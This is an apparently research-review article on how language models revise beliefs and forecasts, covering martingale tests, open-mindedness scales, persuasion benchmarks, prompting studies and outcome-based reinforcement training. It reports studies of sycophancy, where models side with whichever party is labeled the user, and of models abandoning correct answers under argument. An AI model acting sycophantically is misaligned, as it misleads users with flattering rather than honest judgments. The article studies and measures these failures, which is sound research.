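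Drift toward the extremes is not always a mistake either. A model might start with a cautious forecast of 55% and reasonably move to 75% after working through facts it already had. If it did this on most questions, its score would be positive even though its final forecasts were better than its first ones. He and colleagues suggest using the score as a training objective, but on its own it would be a poor one, because a model that never revised its forecasts would get a perfect score of zero.

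Drift also appears when a model isn't arguing for anything. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly while seeing its previous answers. Those answers added no new information, so the probabilities of the options should have stayed the same on average. Instead they shifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Most of the drift disappeared when the prompt already contained five answers that the model had given independently. Kim and colleagues also fine-tuned models to reduce the drift, which improved calibration without lowering accuracy. A steady average is necessary but not sufficient for the martingale property. Still, the result suggests that a model's first stated probability may differ from the one it would settle on.

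### How noise can look like overreaction

These tests all depend on measuring a belief accurately, and measurement errors can make a rational forecaster look erratic. Suppose a model's text supports 60% and the judge reads it as 70%. The next reading will probably be lower even if the model's view hasn't changed. Over many questions, high readings will tend to fall and low ones will tend to rise, which is the pattern a negative Martingale Score indicates.

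The size of the effect is easy to calculate. Let V be the variance of the true beliefs across questions and σ² the variance of the reading errors. If the true beliefs obey the martingale property and the errors are independent, the regression gives

M = −σ² ÷ (V + σ²).

If true beliefs have a standard deviation of 20 points and the errors one of 10, M is −0.01 ÷ 0.05 = −0.2. Noise also inflates the result of the movement test. Each change contains two errors, which add 2σ², or 0.02, to the expected squared change. Ten such steps would add 0.20, almost as much as the 0.21 of total squared movement expected from a 30% forecast before it resolves. He and colleagues did not correct for noise, but since it biases M downward and their scores were mostly positive, their results probably understate entrenchment.

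Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, developed corrections for both tests. For the Martingale Score, they predict the change between two consecutive readings from the reading just before them, because its error doesn't affect that change. They checked this on a simulated agent that followed the rules of probability perfectly but had noisy readings. The correction changed its score from −0.035 to 0.002.

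They then applied the corrected tests to five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, that chose chemistry and biology experiments over ten rounds. In one task, the models picked combinations of base, ligand, solvent, concentration and temperature to improve a reaction. A second model read their reasoning and estimated how likely the tested models thought each option was to belong to the best combination. All five models overreacted to the results. Their beliefs moved about three times as much after the first batch of data as after later ones. The pattern held when the researchers replaced the chemical names with meaningless labels, and when they inferred beliefs from the experiments the models chose.

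Models became entrenched in the study by He and colleagues, where they reasoned onward from their own opening position, but overreacted in the study by Akke and colleagues, where they received a few noisy measurements. People also err in both directions. In card-drawing experiments, they respond too strongly to weak evidence and too weakly to strong evidence. A general instruction to update less, or to update more, would therefore fix one error and worsen the other.

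### Training on an ideal reasoner

He and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Linlu Qiu and colleagues found that models do not revise their estimates of a user's preferences over several rounds of conversation as Bayes' rule requires. Bayes' rule gives the correct new probability when one knows how likely the evidence would be under each possibility. Qiu and colleagues' remedy, *Bayesian teaching*, is to train the model to imitate the predictions of an ideal reasoner that applies the rule exactly.

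Suppose a user is equally likely to care most about price or about speed. A user who cares about price picks the cheapest option 80% of the time, and one who cares about speed picks it 40% of the time. After the user picks the cheapest option once, an ideal reasoner gives a 67% chance that they care about price, and after they pick it twice, 80%. Those probabilities become the training targets. Training on the user's actual preference would instead set each target to 100% or 0%. Those targets are right on average, but each example gives the model much less information about how far one choice should move its estimate.

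Bayesian teaching needs a problem simple enough for someone to compute the ideal answer. Nobody can do that for an election, because the likelihood of a given news story under each outcome is itself a guess. The method is therefore useful for forecasting only if the skill transfers from simple problems to messy ones.

### Carrying a written belief

Developers can also change how a forecasting program records what it finds. Most such programs search the web repeatedly and add the results to the prompt each time. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, adds a short written record that the model rewrites after each search. It contains a probability, a level of confidence, the main evidence on each side and the questions still open. The program takes up to ten such steps and averages the forecasts from five independent attempts.

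Murphy tested it on 400 past questions from ForecastBench, half of them from prediction markets and forecasting sites. For that half, the prompt also contained the crowd's current forecast. The table uses the Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so higher is better.

| Model | Index without the record | Change on market questions | Change overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.2 | +5.3 | +3.0 |
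| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.3 | +4.1 | +2.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 71.2 | −0.6 | −0.4 |

For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the gain on market questions was a fall in Brier score from about 0.045 to 0.025. The crowd's forecasts scored about 0.034. Without the record, the program did worse than the crowd forecast in its prompt, which suggests that its searches moved it too far from a good starting point. The record also reduced the standard deviation between separate attempts on market questions, from 9.4 points to 3.0 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 10.5 to 3.2 for Gemini 3 Flash. The standard deviation rose slightly for GPT-5.4, the model that did not improve. Murphy notes that the record may instead have helped the models write better searches, and the experiment could not separate the two explanations.

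A second experiment tested whether the record can replace the full history. On 100 new questions, one version of the program received only the original question, the latest record and the latest search result. Its index was 75.1, compared with 72.7 for the version that kept the full history. The difference could be due to chance, but removing the rest of the history did not obviously lower the index.

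Murphy also tried applying Bayes' rule explicitly. A model rated from 0 to 10 how typical the search results would be if the event were going to happen, and again if it were not. A program then used the ratio of the two ratings to update the forecast. At full strength, ratings of 8 and 4 would raise a 30% forecast to 45%, after a small adjustment to avoid dividing by zero. On 80 questions, this method did worse than letting the model write its own new probability, with an index of 65.7 at best against 70.4. The best version used 35% of full strength, so the same ratings would raise a 30% forecast only to 35%. One likely reason is that news articles repeat one another, so treating each as independent evidence overstates how much evidence there is.

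The written record does not guarantee sensible revisions. One question asked whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. In one of five attempts, the forecast fell from 50% to 5% after the first search, then rose to 65% when the model found the executive order on the renaming. It stayed there for seven steps before dropping to 28% at the end. The model made this last change without a new search result, when it finally gave weight to signs that the site used static maps, which take a long time to update. The answer was no, so the final forecast of 28% was better than the five-attempt average of 57%. But the squared changes in this attempt, including the final move to zero, add up to 0.78, about three times the 0.25 expected from a start at 50%. A single path can exceed the expected amount by chance, so only an average over many questions would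 show a fault.

### What does "frequent" mean for a model?

People in the tournament chose when to return to a question, and how often they did so was characteristic of each person. Their updating frequency on one half of the questions correlated at 0.98 with their frequency on the other half. A language model produces a new forecast when someone runs it again, so its updating frequency usually depends on how the runs are scheduled. Running it every hour instead of every week would make it update more often without making it more attentive.

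More frequent runs can even do harm, because the answers vary by chance. Gemini 3.1 Pro's separate attempts have a standard deviation of 9.4 points, so making a fresh forecast each day would add about 2 × 0.094² ≈ 0.018 a day to the sum of squared changes, even if nothing happened. After 12 days, the noise alone would reach 0.21, the total expected over the lifetime of a 30% forecast. With the 3-point spread Murphy achieved, reaching that total would take almost four months. Averaging several attempts each day would reduce the noise further.

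How often a model updates is more informative when the model chooses when to update. *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) replayed the news from January to March 2026 one day at a time and let models choose which of 330 forecasts to revise. In early runs, DeepSeek and Qwen models submitted forecasts on the first day and then skipped through the rest of the simulation, so the researchers added prompts that encouraged updating. With these prompts, DeepSeek V4 Pro revised almost every forecast and improved a great deal from a weak start. GLM 5.1 made the fewest revisions and did poorly, even though it was the least overconfident when wrong. This resembles the pattern in human forecasters, but the comparison covers only a handful of models, which differ in many other ways.

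A forecast should stay the same when nothing relevant has happened. *AlphaBet* prompts the model not to force a change and to treat an unchanged forecast as valid if it is justified. In the tournament, people who often re-entered the same number were slightly less accurate, perhaps because they had stopped looking for reasons to change it. A model's forecast record doesn't show whether an unchanged number followed a thorough search or no search, so researchers need to check what the model read.

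Notes from earlier dates could make a model's revisions more consistent, but the evidence is mixed. Ye and colleagues gave their 12 models a notebook that carried the previous assessment and evidence from one date to the next. The notebook cut the cost of research by a median of 24%, but it improved the Brier score of only six models. Goel and colleagues found that such notes can hurt, because models sometimes treated their own earlier explanations as established facts and then made overconfident mistakes.

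Both of those studies replay past events. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) followed GPT-5's estimates of economic indicators in real time. The largest tenth of the model's revisions did not cluster within 24 hours of updates to estimates published by three regional Federal Reserve banks, and for two of the banks they fell in that window less often than expected. GPT-5 was therefore probably not copying those estimates. But revisions caused by random variation between runs would not cluster around the updates either, so the result doesn't show what drove GPT-5's revisions.

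Repeated runs on the same date could settle this, because news cannot cause the differences between them. Researchers could estimate the variance between runs, subtract twice that variance from the squared change in forecast between dates, and compare the remainder with the reduction in uncertainty. Ye and colleagues already ran each model four times at fixed dates, so their data may be enough for a first attempt.

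## Can active open-mindedness be measured in a model?

Psychologists study open-mindedness directly, under the name *actively open-minded thinking*. It can't be inferred from the number and size of a forecaster's revisions. Jonathan Baron, who developed the concept in the 1980s, later worked on the Good Judgment Project. In his account, good thinkers search for evidence against the belief they favor instead of just listening politely to objections. They weigh that evidence as fairly as evidence for the belief, and they change their minds if the evidence warrants it.

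### The questionnaire and what it predicts in people

Researchers usually measure active open-mindedness by asking people how much they agree with a list of statements. *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement* (Stanovich and Toplak, 2023), which recommends a scale of 13 statements, includes one to the effect that people should always revise their beliefs when they get new evidence. It also includes one to the effect that people should ignore evidence against beliefs they already hold, and agreeing with that one lowers the score. *On the belief that beliefs should change according to evidence* (Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues, 2020) used eight statements to find out whether people think beliefs ought to change with evidence, a rule that is easier to endorse than to follow.

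The evidence that people who score high on active open-mindedness practice it is mixed. In 1997 Keith Stanovich and Richard West found that people with higher scores evaluated arguments more accurately, regardless of their own beliefs. But Stanovich and Toplak find it paradoxical that the scale predicts performance on many reasoning tests yet does not predict whether people avoid favoring their own side, which is central to the concept.

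In *The role of actively open-minded thinking in information acquisition, accuracy, and calibration*, Haran, Ritov and Mellers (2013) tested whether actively open-minded people make better estimates. In three studies, people estimated or predicted uncertain quantities, with varying control over how much information they could collect first. The researchers also measured grit, enjoyment of hard thinking, and the tendency to hold out for the best option rather than settle for a good one. Of these traits, only active open-mindedness predicted performance. Open-minded people collected more information, and people who collected more information did better, so the trait seems to help by leading people to search longer.

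Haran and colleagues note that this benefit depends on there being useful information to find. It may also be small among people who already search a lot, which would help explain why the questionnaire's correlation with accuracy was only 0.10 among the Good Judgment Project's volunteers.

### Why a model's answers to a questionnaire are weak evidence

Researchers can interpret a person's score because they have compared many people's scores with their behavior. They would have to do the same for language models. A model's training text includes psychological scales and many descriptions of good reasoning, and chat training rewards answers that people approve of. A model can therefore give the open-minded response to every statement without being any more open-minded in how it treats evidence.

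In *The Effect of Belief Boxes and Open-mindedness on Persuasion*, Bilgin, Sami and colleagues (2025) told three models how open-minded to be, using five levels, and then gave them a personality test. Phi-4's open-mindedness score rose from 3 out of 100 at the lowest level to 56 at the highest. Llama 3.3's score rose from 30 to 77 at the middle level and then fell to 71. Since an instruction can move a score by 50 points, the score depends on the prompt at least as much as on the model.

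The test was the Big Five Inventory-2, whose open-mindedness scale covers curiosity, imagination and interest in art, but not how someone treats contrary evidence. Bilgin and colleagues do not claim that the test is valid for models, and their results give a reason to doubt that it is. At the two highest levels, Phi-4 changed its stated beliefs more often than Llama 3.3, even though Llama 3.3 had higher test scores.

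### Why changing one's mind more often is not judging better

The researchers measured changes of belief using 46 ethical dilemmas from different professions. Each came with a winning and a losing argument from an earlier debate. The researchers wrote one side's belief into the model's prompt, showed the model the other side's argument, and asked whether it had changed its belief. In some trials the model started with the losing belief and saw the winning argument, and in others the reverse.

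When instructed to be more open-minded, the models yielded more often to both winning and losing arguments. Suppose one model changes its mind after 60% of strong arguments and 20% of weak ones, while another does so after 80% of both. The second changes its mind twice as often, but it is just as likely to do so after a weak argument as after a strong one. The gap between the two rates, 40 percentage points for the first model and zero for the second, is a better measure of judgment than either rate alone.

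In another experiment, Bilgin and colleagues instructed every model to adopt the highest level of open-mindedness. A model that held the correct answer to a multiple-choice question debated an opponent that held a wrong one. Llama 3.3 and Phi-4 each gave up the correct answer in about 18% of debates, and GPT-4o mini did so in 3%. The models yielded slightly less often to three opponents than to one, so they were not simply following the majority. The researchers did not run the same debates at a lower level of open-mindedness, so it is unclear how much of the yielding the instruction caused.

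### Do models test their own ideas?

Psychologists have also studied what evidence people look for when nobody is arguing with them. In a 1960 experiment, Peter Wason told participants that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a hidden rule. They tried to discover it by proposing other triples and learning whether each one fit. Someone who guessed "even numbers going up by two" might test 8, 10, 12 and hear "yes", which seems to confirm the guess. But the rule was any three increasing numbers. Testing 1, 2, 3 would have exposed the mistake, because it breaks the guessed rule but still gets a "yes".

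Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, gave language models a similar task with new rules, such as "all odd" or "the middle number is the largest". A model stated its current guess, proposed a triple, learned whether it fit, and repeated this for up to 45 turns. The researchers measured confirmation bias with the ratio

tests that break the current guess ÷ tests that fit it.

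A ratio below 1 means the model mostly tried to confirm its guess. In Wason's study, the ratio averaged 1.79 among people whose first announced rule was correct and 0.24 among the rest. With an ordinary prompt, every model had a ratio between 0.14 and 0.72.

The researchers then tried two prompts based on methods that help people. *Think-in-Opposites* tells the model to choose a property of its last triple and propose a triple with the opposite property. *Dual-Goal* asks for two rules at once, one for triples that fit and one for triples that do not. The table averages results for six models that wrote out their reasoning first and five that did not, with three Qwen3 models tested both ways.

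| Type of model | Prompt | Rules discovered | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| With reasoning | Ordinary | 42% | 0.30 |
| With reasoning | Think-in-Opposites | 55% | 0.46 |
| With reasoning | Dual-Goal | 57% | 0.65 |
| Without reasoning | Ordinary | 19% | 0.44 |
| Without reasoning | Think-in-Opposites | 25% | 0.50 |
| Without reasoning | Dual-Goal | 13% | 0.46 |

Both prompts helped the reasoning models, but Dual-Goal made the other models worse on average. Some of the improvement may come from longer reasoning rather than better tests. Qwen3-8B wrote about twice as many tokens per turn with Dual-Goal as with the ordinary prompt.

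Among models of the same type, those with higher ratios tended to discover more rules. But turning on reasoning in the three Qwen3 models lowered their ratios even though they discovered more rules. Qwen3-32B's discovery rate rose from 33% to 41%, while its ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.14. The ratio therefore cannot rank models of different types by how well they investigate.

A test that fits the current guess can also be the right one to run because, as Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge, it can disprove a guess that is too broad. If the guess is "increasing numbers" and the true rule is "increasing even numbers", the sequence 1, 2, 3 fits the guess but gets a "no". A better measure would score each test by how much it is expected to narrow down the possible rules. The simple ratio works in this experiment because most of the hidden rules were broad.

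The researchers also fine-tuned Qwen3 models on tests that the same models had proposed with the Think-in-Opposites prompt. The fine-tuned models did better on new number rules without the prompt, and also at working out which objects switched on a machine. In mathematics, the models could retry a problem up to five times after learning that their answer was wrong. The fine-tuned Qwen3-8B eventually solved 60% of problems from the AIME 2025 competition, compared with 33% for the original. The gain for Qwen3-32B, from 73% to 80%, could be due to chance.

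The mathematics result is impressive for a model trained only on number rules, but it does not show better judgment of criticism. The model was told it was wrong only when it was wrong, so always abandoning its previous answer would have been the best policy. A stricter test would also challenge some correct answers.

### How far do arguments move a model?

In *MILLSTONE*, Triedman and Shmatikov (2025) measured how arguments change models' positions on 107 issues contested in the United States, from gun control to whether golf is a sport. They took human-written arguments from a website run by Encyclopædia Britannica. Each model answered neutrally worded questions with no arguments, with arguments for one side only, with three arguments for one side and one for the other, or with equal numbers for both sides. Five models answered questions on all the issues, and four others answered questions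 on the ten on which the first five had disagreed most.

Most positions shifted toward the side with more arguments. Without arguments, Claude 3.5 Haiku was evenly split on whether to take down historic statues. It always favored removal when given only arguments for it, and opposed removal 97% of the time when given only arguments against. A single dissenting argument could have a large effect. Llama 3.1 405B always gave a negative verdict on the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 US health insurance law, when given only negative arguments. Adding one positive argument cut the share of negative verdicts to 7%.

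The study combines these shifts into an open-mindedness score from 0 to 100. On the ten most divisive issues, Grok 3 had the highest score, 10.6, which was 39% above the median. The score counts a shift only if the model's most common answer changes sides, and it gives the most weight to changes that follow balanced arguments. A model that starts entirely on one side and switches completely whenever most of the arguments oppose its position would earn only 33 points, even though that seems a reasonable response. To score higher, the model would have to switch when the arguments were balanced or when most of them supported its original position.

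Triedman and Shmatikov describe the score as a measure of how easily others can manipulate a model's opinions, and they do not claim that a higher score is better. The issues have no agreed right answers, and the experiment varied the number of arguments on each side but not their quality, so it shows that models respond to arguments but not whether they respond more to good ones.

A single score can also hide opposite errors in the same model. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, studied Gemma 3, GPT-4o and o1-preview. They could measure a model's confidence when it had no memory of its first answer, which is impossible with people. They found that choosing an answer raised a model's confidence in it and made the model less likely to change it. But the models also gave much more weight to opposing advice than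 to supporting advice, which departed from Bayes' rule.

### Separating open-mindedness from sycophancy

A user's criticism may give a model reason to think its answer is wrong, but it also reveals what the user would like to hear. A *sycophantic* model tends to side with the user regardless of the merits. It will look open-minded when the user argues against its answer, and stubborn when a document contradicts an answer the user likes. The Martingale Score also cannot distinguish whether a model changed its belief because of good reasons or to please the user, since it measures only whether changes in belief are predictable.

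Which side a model takes in a dispute can depend very heavily on which side is the user's. For *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) wrote 60 disputes, such as roommates disagreeing about when to wash the dishes. Every prompt gave both parties' accounts in full and asked the model to choose a side. For each dispute, the researchers changed only which account they labeled "my side" and which came first, so any effect of the label was bias.

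Labeling a party as the user raised the log odds (the natural logarithm of the odds) that the model would choose that party by an average of 9.3 in GPT-4.1 and 16.1 in Qwen2.5-7B. A rise of 9.2 takes a party from a 1% chance of being chosen to a 99% chance. In a minority of disputes, however, the label made GPT-4.1 less likely to favor the user.

None of the three prompt instructions made GPT-4.1 or Qwen2.5-7B impartial. When GPT-4.1 was told not to be sycophantic, its bias reversed, and being the user lowered a party's log odds by 5.9. Telling it to ignore which party was the user, or to answer as if it did not know, reduced the bias but did not remove it. Qwen2.5-7B remained strongly biased toward the user under all three instructions.

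A more successful approach was to show the model the verdict of a second copy, which had seen the same dispute with neutral labels such as "Person D". Both models usually adopted this verdict. GPT-4.1 did so 83% of the time when the verdict favored the user and 76% when it did not, so a smaller bias remained. Testers can also compare any answer with the one the model gives to the neutral version, which does not reveal the user's side.

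This experiment isolates sycophancy, but measuring open-mindedness also requires changing the quality of the arguments. Testers could cross the two factors, giving the model either a sound or a flawed argument against its answer, from a user who clearly wants it either to change the answer or to keep it. Suppose a model then changed its answer this often:

| The user wants the model to | Sound argument | Flawed argument |
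|---|---|---|
| Change its answer | 90% | 70% |
| Keep its answer | 50% | 30% |

A sound argument makes the model 20 percentage points more likely to change its answer, averaged over the two kinds of user, while a user's wish for a change makes it 40 points more likely, averaged over the two kinds of argument. A tester who tried only sound arguments from users who wanted a change would see the model change its answer 90% of the time and might conclude that it was very open-minded. The sound and flawed arguments should match in length and tone, and the model's first answer should be right in half the trials, so that neither style nor a habit of switching can explain the result.

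Problems with known probabilities would allow a more exact version. Suppose an event has a 30% base rate. Evidence that is four times as likely if the event is going to happen should raise the forecast to 63%, while evidence that is only 1.2 times as likely should raise it to 34%. The user could hope for the event in half the trials and against it in the other half, which makes no difference to the correct forecast. Testers could then fit

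change in forecast = a × correct change + b × user's wish + error,

where the wish is +1 if the user hopes for the event and −1 if the user hopes against it. An ideal model would have a = 1 and b = 0. A value of a below 1 indicates stubbornness, a value above 1 indicates overreaction, and b measures sycophancy in percentage points.

Each of the experiments above supplies part of this design. Christian and Mazor changed the user's side and kept the arguments fixed, while Triedman and Shmatikov changed the balance of arguments and kept the wording neutral. Bilgin and colleagues used arguments that had won or lost a debate, which is a rough measure of quality, but did not vary what the user wanted.

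### Can written reasons reveal open-mindedness?

Researchers have looked for signs of skill in the explanations forecasters often give for their numbers. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text*, by Shi Zong, Alan Ritter and Eduard Hovy (2020), was one of several early studies that used tools such as word lists and sentiment scores. Research of this kind found, for example, that people who wrote in the first person tended to be more accurate. Such tools can count words like "however" but cannot detect whether a forecaster has taken an objection seriously.

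In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for more complex patterns of reasoning. They defined 60 and had GPT-4o score each as absent, partly present or clearly present in 55,463 explanations from the Good Judgment Project. They then combined the scores into one number with LASSO, a form of regression that shrinks the weights of weak predictors and drops many of them.

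The combined score correlated at 0.19 with the accuracy of single forecasts and at 0.51 with the accuracy of forecasters over a season. Older text-analysis tools reached 0.06 and 0.39. The combined score also predicted accuracy on questions that resolved in 2025, after GPT-4o's training data ended, with correlations of 0.16 and 0.46. It was better at identifying weak forecasters than at identifying the best ones.

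One pattern, "Actively Open Minded", was a willingness to seek out and reflect on contrary evidence and to change one's mind because of it. It added almost nothing to the prediction of accuracy once the other patterns were known. LASSO dropped it for single forecasts and gave it a weight of 0.003 for forecasters. The largest weight for forecasters was 0.046, for explanations that matched the forecast. "Confirmation Bias", a sign of a closed mind, was more informative, with a weight of −0.010 for single forecasts and −0.017 for forecasters. Open-minded explanations may still be related to accuracy, because LASSO can drop a pattern that overlaps with others.

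These results come from explanations that people wrote, and applying the method to models raises further problems. GPT-4o might give very different scores if it were asked to look for open-mindedness alone. When Karvetski and colleagues had it score the patterns one at a time instead of all together, only 60% of the scores stayed the same, and it found clear evidence of a mismatch between forecast and explanation in 497 of 500 cases.

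Human readers are not a reliable alternative. In one season of the tournament, forecasters rated how useful other people's explanations were. The ratings had a correlation of only 0.07 with accuracy, but 0.62 with the square root of the explanation's length, which was almost unrelated to accuracy. In the later study, the ratings' correlation with accuracy was 0.19, slightly above the 0.16 for the combined score. Still, a model that writes long, balanced explanations could easily impress readers without forecasting well.

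Rewarding a model for open-minded explanations could teach it to write them without improving its forecasts. Among 413 new forecasters in the tournament, randomly assigned training increased statistical reasoning and the use of facts in explanations, but the trained and untrained groups were almost equally accurate. To find out whether a model's counterarguments affect its forecast, researchers could replace a weak objection in its reasoning with a strong one and check whether the probability changes.

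## Does prompting or training on outcomes make models better forecasters?

Developers can try to make a model forecast like a superforecaster by describing good forecasting habits in the prompt or by training the model on events whose outcomes are known. Prompting has made little difference in controlled tests. Training has clearly helped small models, but web search and the strength of the starting model seem to contribute at least as much to the accuracy of the best systems.

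### Do superforecaster prompts work?

In 2024 Sarah Pratt and colleagues tested whether language models could use human forecasting strategies, and found that the models still struggled to predict events. A year later, *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, co-written by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers of the Good Judgment Project, reported a larger test, which compared 37 prompts with a control prompt that only asked for a probability. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 405B each forecast 100 ForecastBench questions that resolved in December 2024, months after the models' training data ended. The prompts contained no news. The models' average Brier scores were between 0.208 and 0.227, slightly below the 0.25 they would have scored by always answering 50%.

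The table shows the estimated effect of some of the prompts. A negative number means better forecasts.

| Prompt | What it asks for | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency-Based Reasoning | How many of 100 similar cases would turn out this way | −0.014 |
| Base Rate First | Start from how often similar events have happened | −0.011 |
| Pros & Cons | List reasons for and against | −0.009 |
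| Superforecasting Persona | Answer as a superforecaster | −0.001 |
| Anti-Biasing (Round Numbers) | Avoid favoring round numbers | +0.011 |
| Bayesian Reasoning | Reason by Bayes' rule | +0.030 |
| Propose-Evaluate-Select | Propose answers, evaluate them and pick one | +0.033 |

With 37 prompts, about two would look significant at the 5% level by chance. The researchers therefore used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which aims to keep false positives to about 5% of the results that pass. Only the last two prompts in the table passed, and both made forecasts worse. The published results seem to apply the correction twice, but even after one correction the best prompt would have had an adjusted p-value of 0.128 and missed the cutoff.

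A simpler analysis found that the two prompts about base rates and one called Step-Back helped. It probably overstates how certain those gains are, because it treated all the forecasts made with a prompt as independent even though four models were answering the same questions.

The Bayesian prompt made the models' forecasts bolder, at an average of 20 percentage points from 50%, compared with 13 for the control. Bold forecasts are penalized more when they are wrong. But boldness doesn't fully explain the harm, because asking for step-by-step reasoning moved forecasts to 17 points from 50%, about as far as Propose-Evaluate-Select did, without making them worse.

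A second study tested 18 longer prompts and added two reasoning models, o1 and o1-mini. Some of the prompts combined the more promising short prompts, while others came from earlier research or from OpenAI's and Anthropic's prompt-writing tools. None helped significantly. In the main analysis, a prompt written by superforecasters worsened the Brier score by 0.023. The prompt's instructions were to state the odds, think of two or three related statements, and give new odds assuming each was true.

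Nobody appears to have repeated the full experiment on the models of late 2026, but the evidence from models released in between is similar. In 2025 Benjamin Wilson of Metaculus used software to search for better prompts. The prompts it found improved the very small GPT-4.1 nano significantly and GPT-4.1 moderately, but did not improve the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Instructions on how to reason may add little when a model already reasons at length.

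Even GPT-4.1's gain did not carry over to live forecasting. The software had judged prompts by how closely the forecasts matched those of the Metaculus crowd. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a Metaculus review of 11 analyses, reports that in a tournament that fall, GPT-4.1 scored 2.76 points per question with the optimized prompt and 4.71 with the ordinary one. Prompts with "Bayesian" in their titles did worse in this work as well, though the samples were small. In *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Self-Improve* (2025), Kacholia let nine models study their own forecasting results and revise their prompts, but this did not make them more accurate.

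Using base rates is the one technique that has repeatedly shown a possible benefit. When Metaculus surveyed bot makers after the fall 2025 tournament, 40% of the top 15 winners said their bots calculated base rates explicitly, compared with 7% of the bottom half. This is only a correlation, and careful bot makers may also do many other things well.

### How outcome training works

*Outcome training* uses reinforcement learning to reward a model's forecasts according to how the events turned out. *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (2024) describes an earlier method without reinforcement learning, which was to prompt a model in various ways for forecasts and explanations, then fine-tune another model on those that beat the human crowd.

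In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), Benjamin Turtel and colleagues trained a model by rewarding its forecasts directly. They used 10,000 real and 90,000 synthetic yes/no questions, each with news articles from before the forecast date. Their best system combined seven runs and had a Brier score of 0.190 on recent questions, a better score than much larger frontier models got. In simulated bets on the prediction market Polymarket, it made $52, a return of 10%. Some of its advantage may come from combining runs rather than from training.

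Training needs many questions, and waiting for events to resolve would take too long. Researchers instead use events that happened after the model's training data ended, so the model still has to predict them. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, automated the whole process of making such questions. They collected about 248,000 news articles published between June 2023 and April 2025. One model wrote up to three questions per article, such as who would become prime minister of Ukraine by 17 July 2025. A second model rejected questions that were ambiguous or that the article did not answer, and chose the best one left. The process reduced about 745,000 draft questions to 52,183.

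Most of these questions ask for a name or a place. On a yes/no question, a model can reason badly and still be right half the time, so training often reinforces bad reasoning. A lucky guess is much rarer when the question asks for, say, the name of a politician in Ukraine.

### Keeping the answer out

A model can learn nothing about forecasting from a question that reveals its answer. Of the questions that Chandak and colleagues' software selected, more than 40% contained the exact words of the answer. The second model rewrote or rejected about 90% of these, and a text search removed the rest. When the researchers trained a model on 30,000 unfiltered questions, it became worse at forecasting. Training on 10,000 questions that had passed every filter produced a better model than training on 30,000 that had been filtered only for leaked answers.

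The news that accompanies a question can also reveal the outcome. Even with a cutoff date, a search engine can return later information, because publishers update old articles and the ranking of results can reflect later events. Chandak and colleagues instead used static monthly snapshots of news sites and excluded articles from the final month before each question resolved.

Some leaks are harder to remove. An article may report an event weeks after it happened, so earlier articles already contain the answer. The researchers checked for this in their test questions, but checking all the training questions would have cost too much.

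The same problems affect *backtests*, which score a model on past events. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes a system whose developers reported a Brier score of 0.0934 on 177 past questions, against 0.0952 for the human crowd. Other researchers could not reproduce this result on different questions, and the articles the system retrieved may have included later information. Telling a model to pretend it does not know an outcome does not solve the problem either, and one study that tried it found a 52% gap in Brier score.

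The surest protection is to ask about events that have not happened yet, though this means waiting for the outcomes. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a training system in which a model searches for evidence on open questions and gets its reward once they resolve.

### Scoring the forecasts

For yes/no questions, Chandak and colleagues used the Brier score as the reward. For open questions, the model gives an answer and a confidence q. If c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

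reward = 2c − (q − c)².

This is RLCR's reward plus one more point for a correct answer. The extra point does not depend on q, so the model still does best by stating its honest confidence. But the extra point makes guessing more worthwhile on hard questions. Suppose the model's best guess has a 10% chance of being right. Under RLCR's reward, the model earns 0.1² = 0.01 on average by guessing, barely more than the zero it could get by writing "Unknown" with 0% confidence. With the extra point, it earns 0.11 on average by guessing.

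When trained with RLCR's reward, the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time. Adding the extra point reduced this to about 4% and made the model right more often, without changing its calibration-sensitive score. Rewarding correctness alone made the model so overconfident that it would have scored better by stating 0% confidence every time.

The training algorithm was GRPO, which TruthRL also used, and the model made eight forecasts per question. The prompts included zero to five news excerpts, chosen at random, to teach the model to work with varying amounts of information.

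### What the training achieved

The trained model, OpenForecaster 8B, started as Qwen3-8B. It was right 33% of the time on 302 open questions from May to August 2025, drawn from different news outlets than the training data. On these questions, it was more accurate than a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters and had a better combined score for accuracy and calibration than GPT-OSS-120B. On 449 yes/no questions from Metaculus, it did better than DeepSeek-R1 but clearly worse than GPT-OSS-120B.

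The gains depended on the type of question. In a smaller experiment, training on open questions alone raised accuracy on other open questions from 19.3% to 22.4% but did not improve forecasts on Metaculus's yes/no questions. Training on yes/no questions alone improved yes/no forecasts but not answers to open questions. The final model needed training on both types, which suggests that it partly learned how to handle particular question formats.

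Calibration also improved on three tests that don't involve forecasting: SimpleQA, graduate-level science questions, and the broad multiple-choice test MMLU-Pro. The model had no news or search results for these tests. The improvement is encouraging because training on mathematics or document questions had left large calibration errors on SimpleQA. However, a model that was overconfident everywhere could improve as much just by lowering its confidence everywhere.

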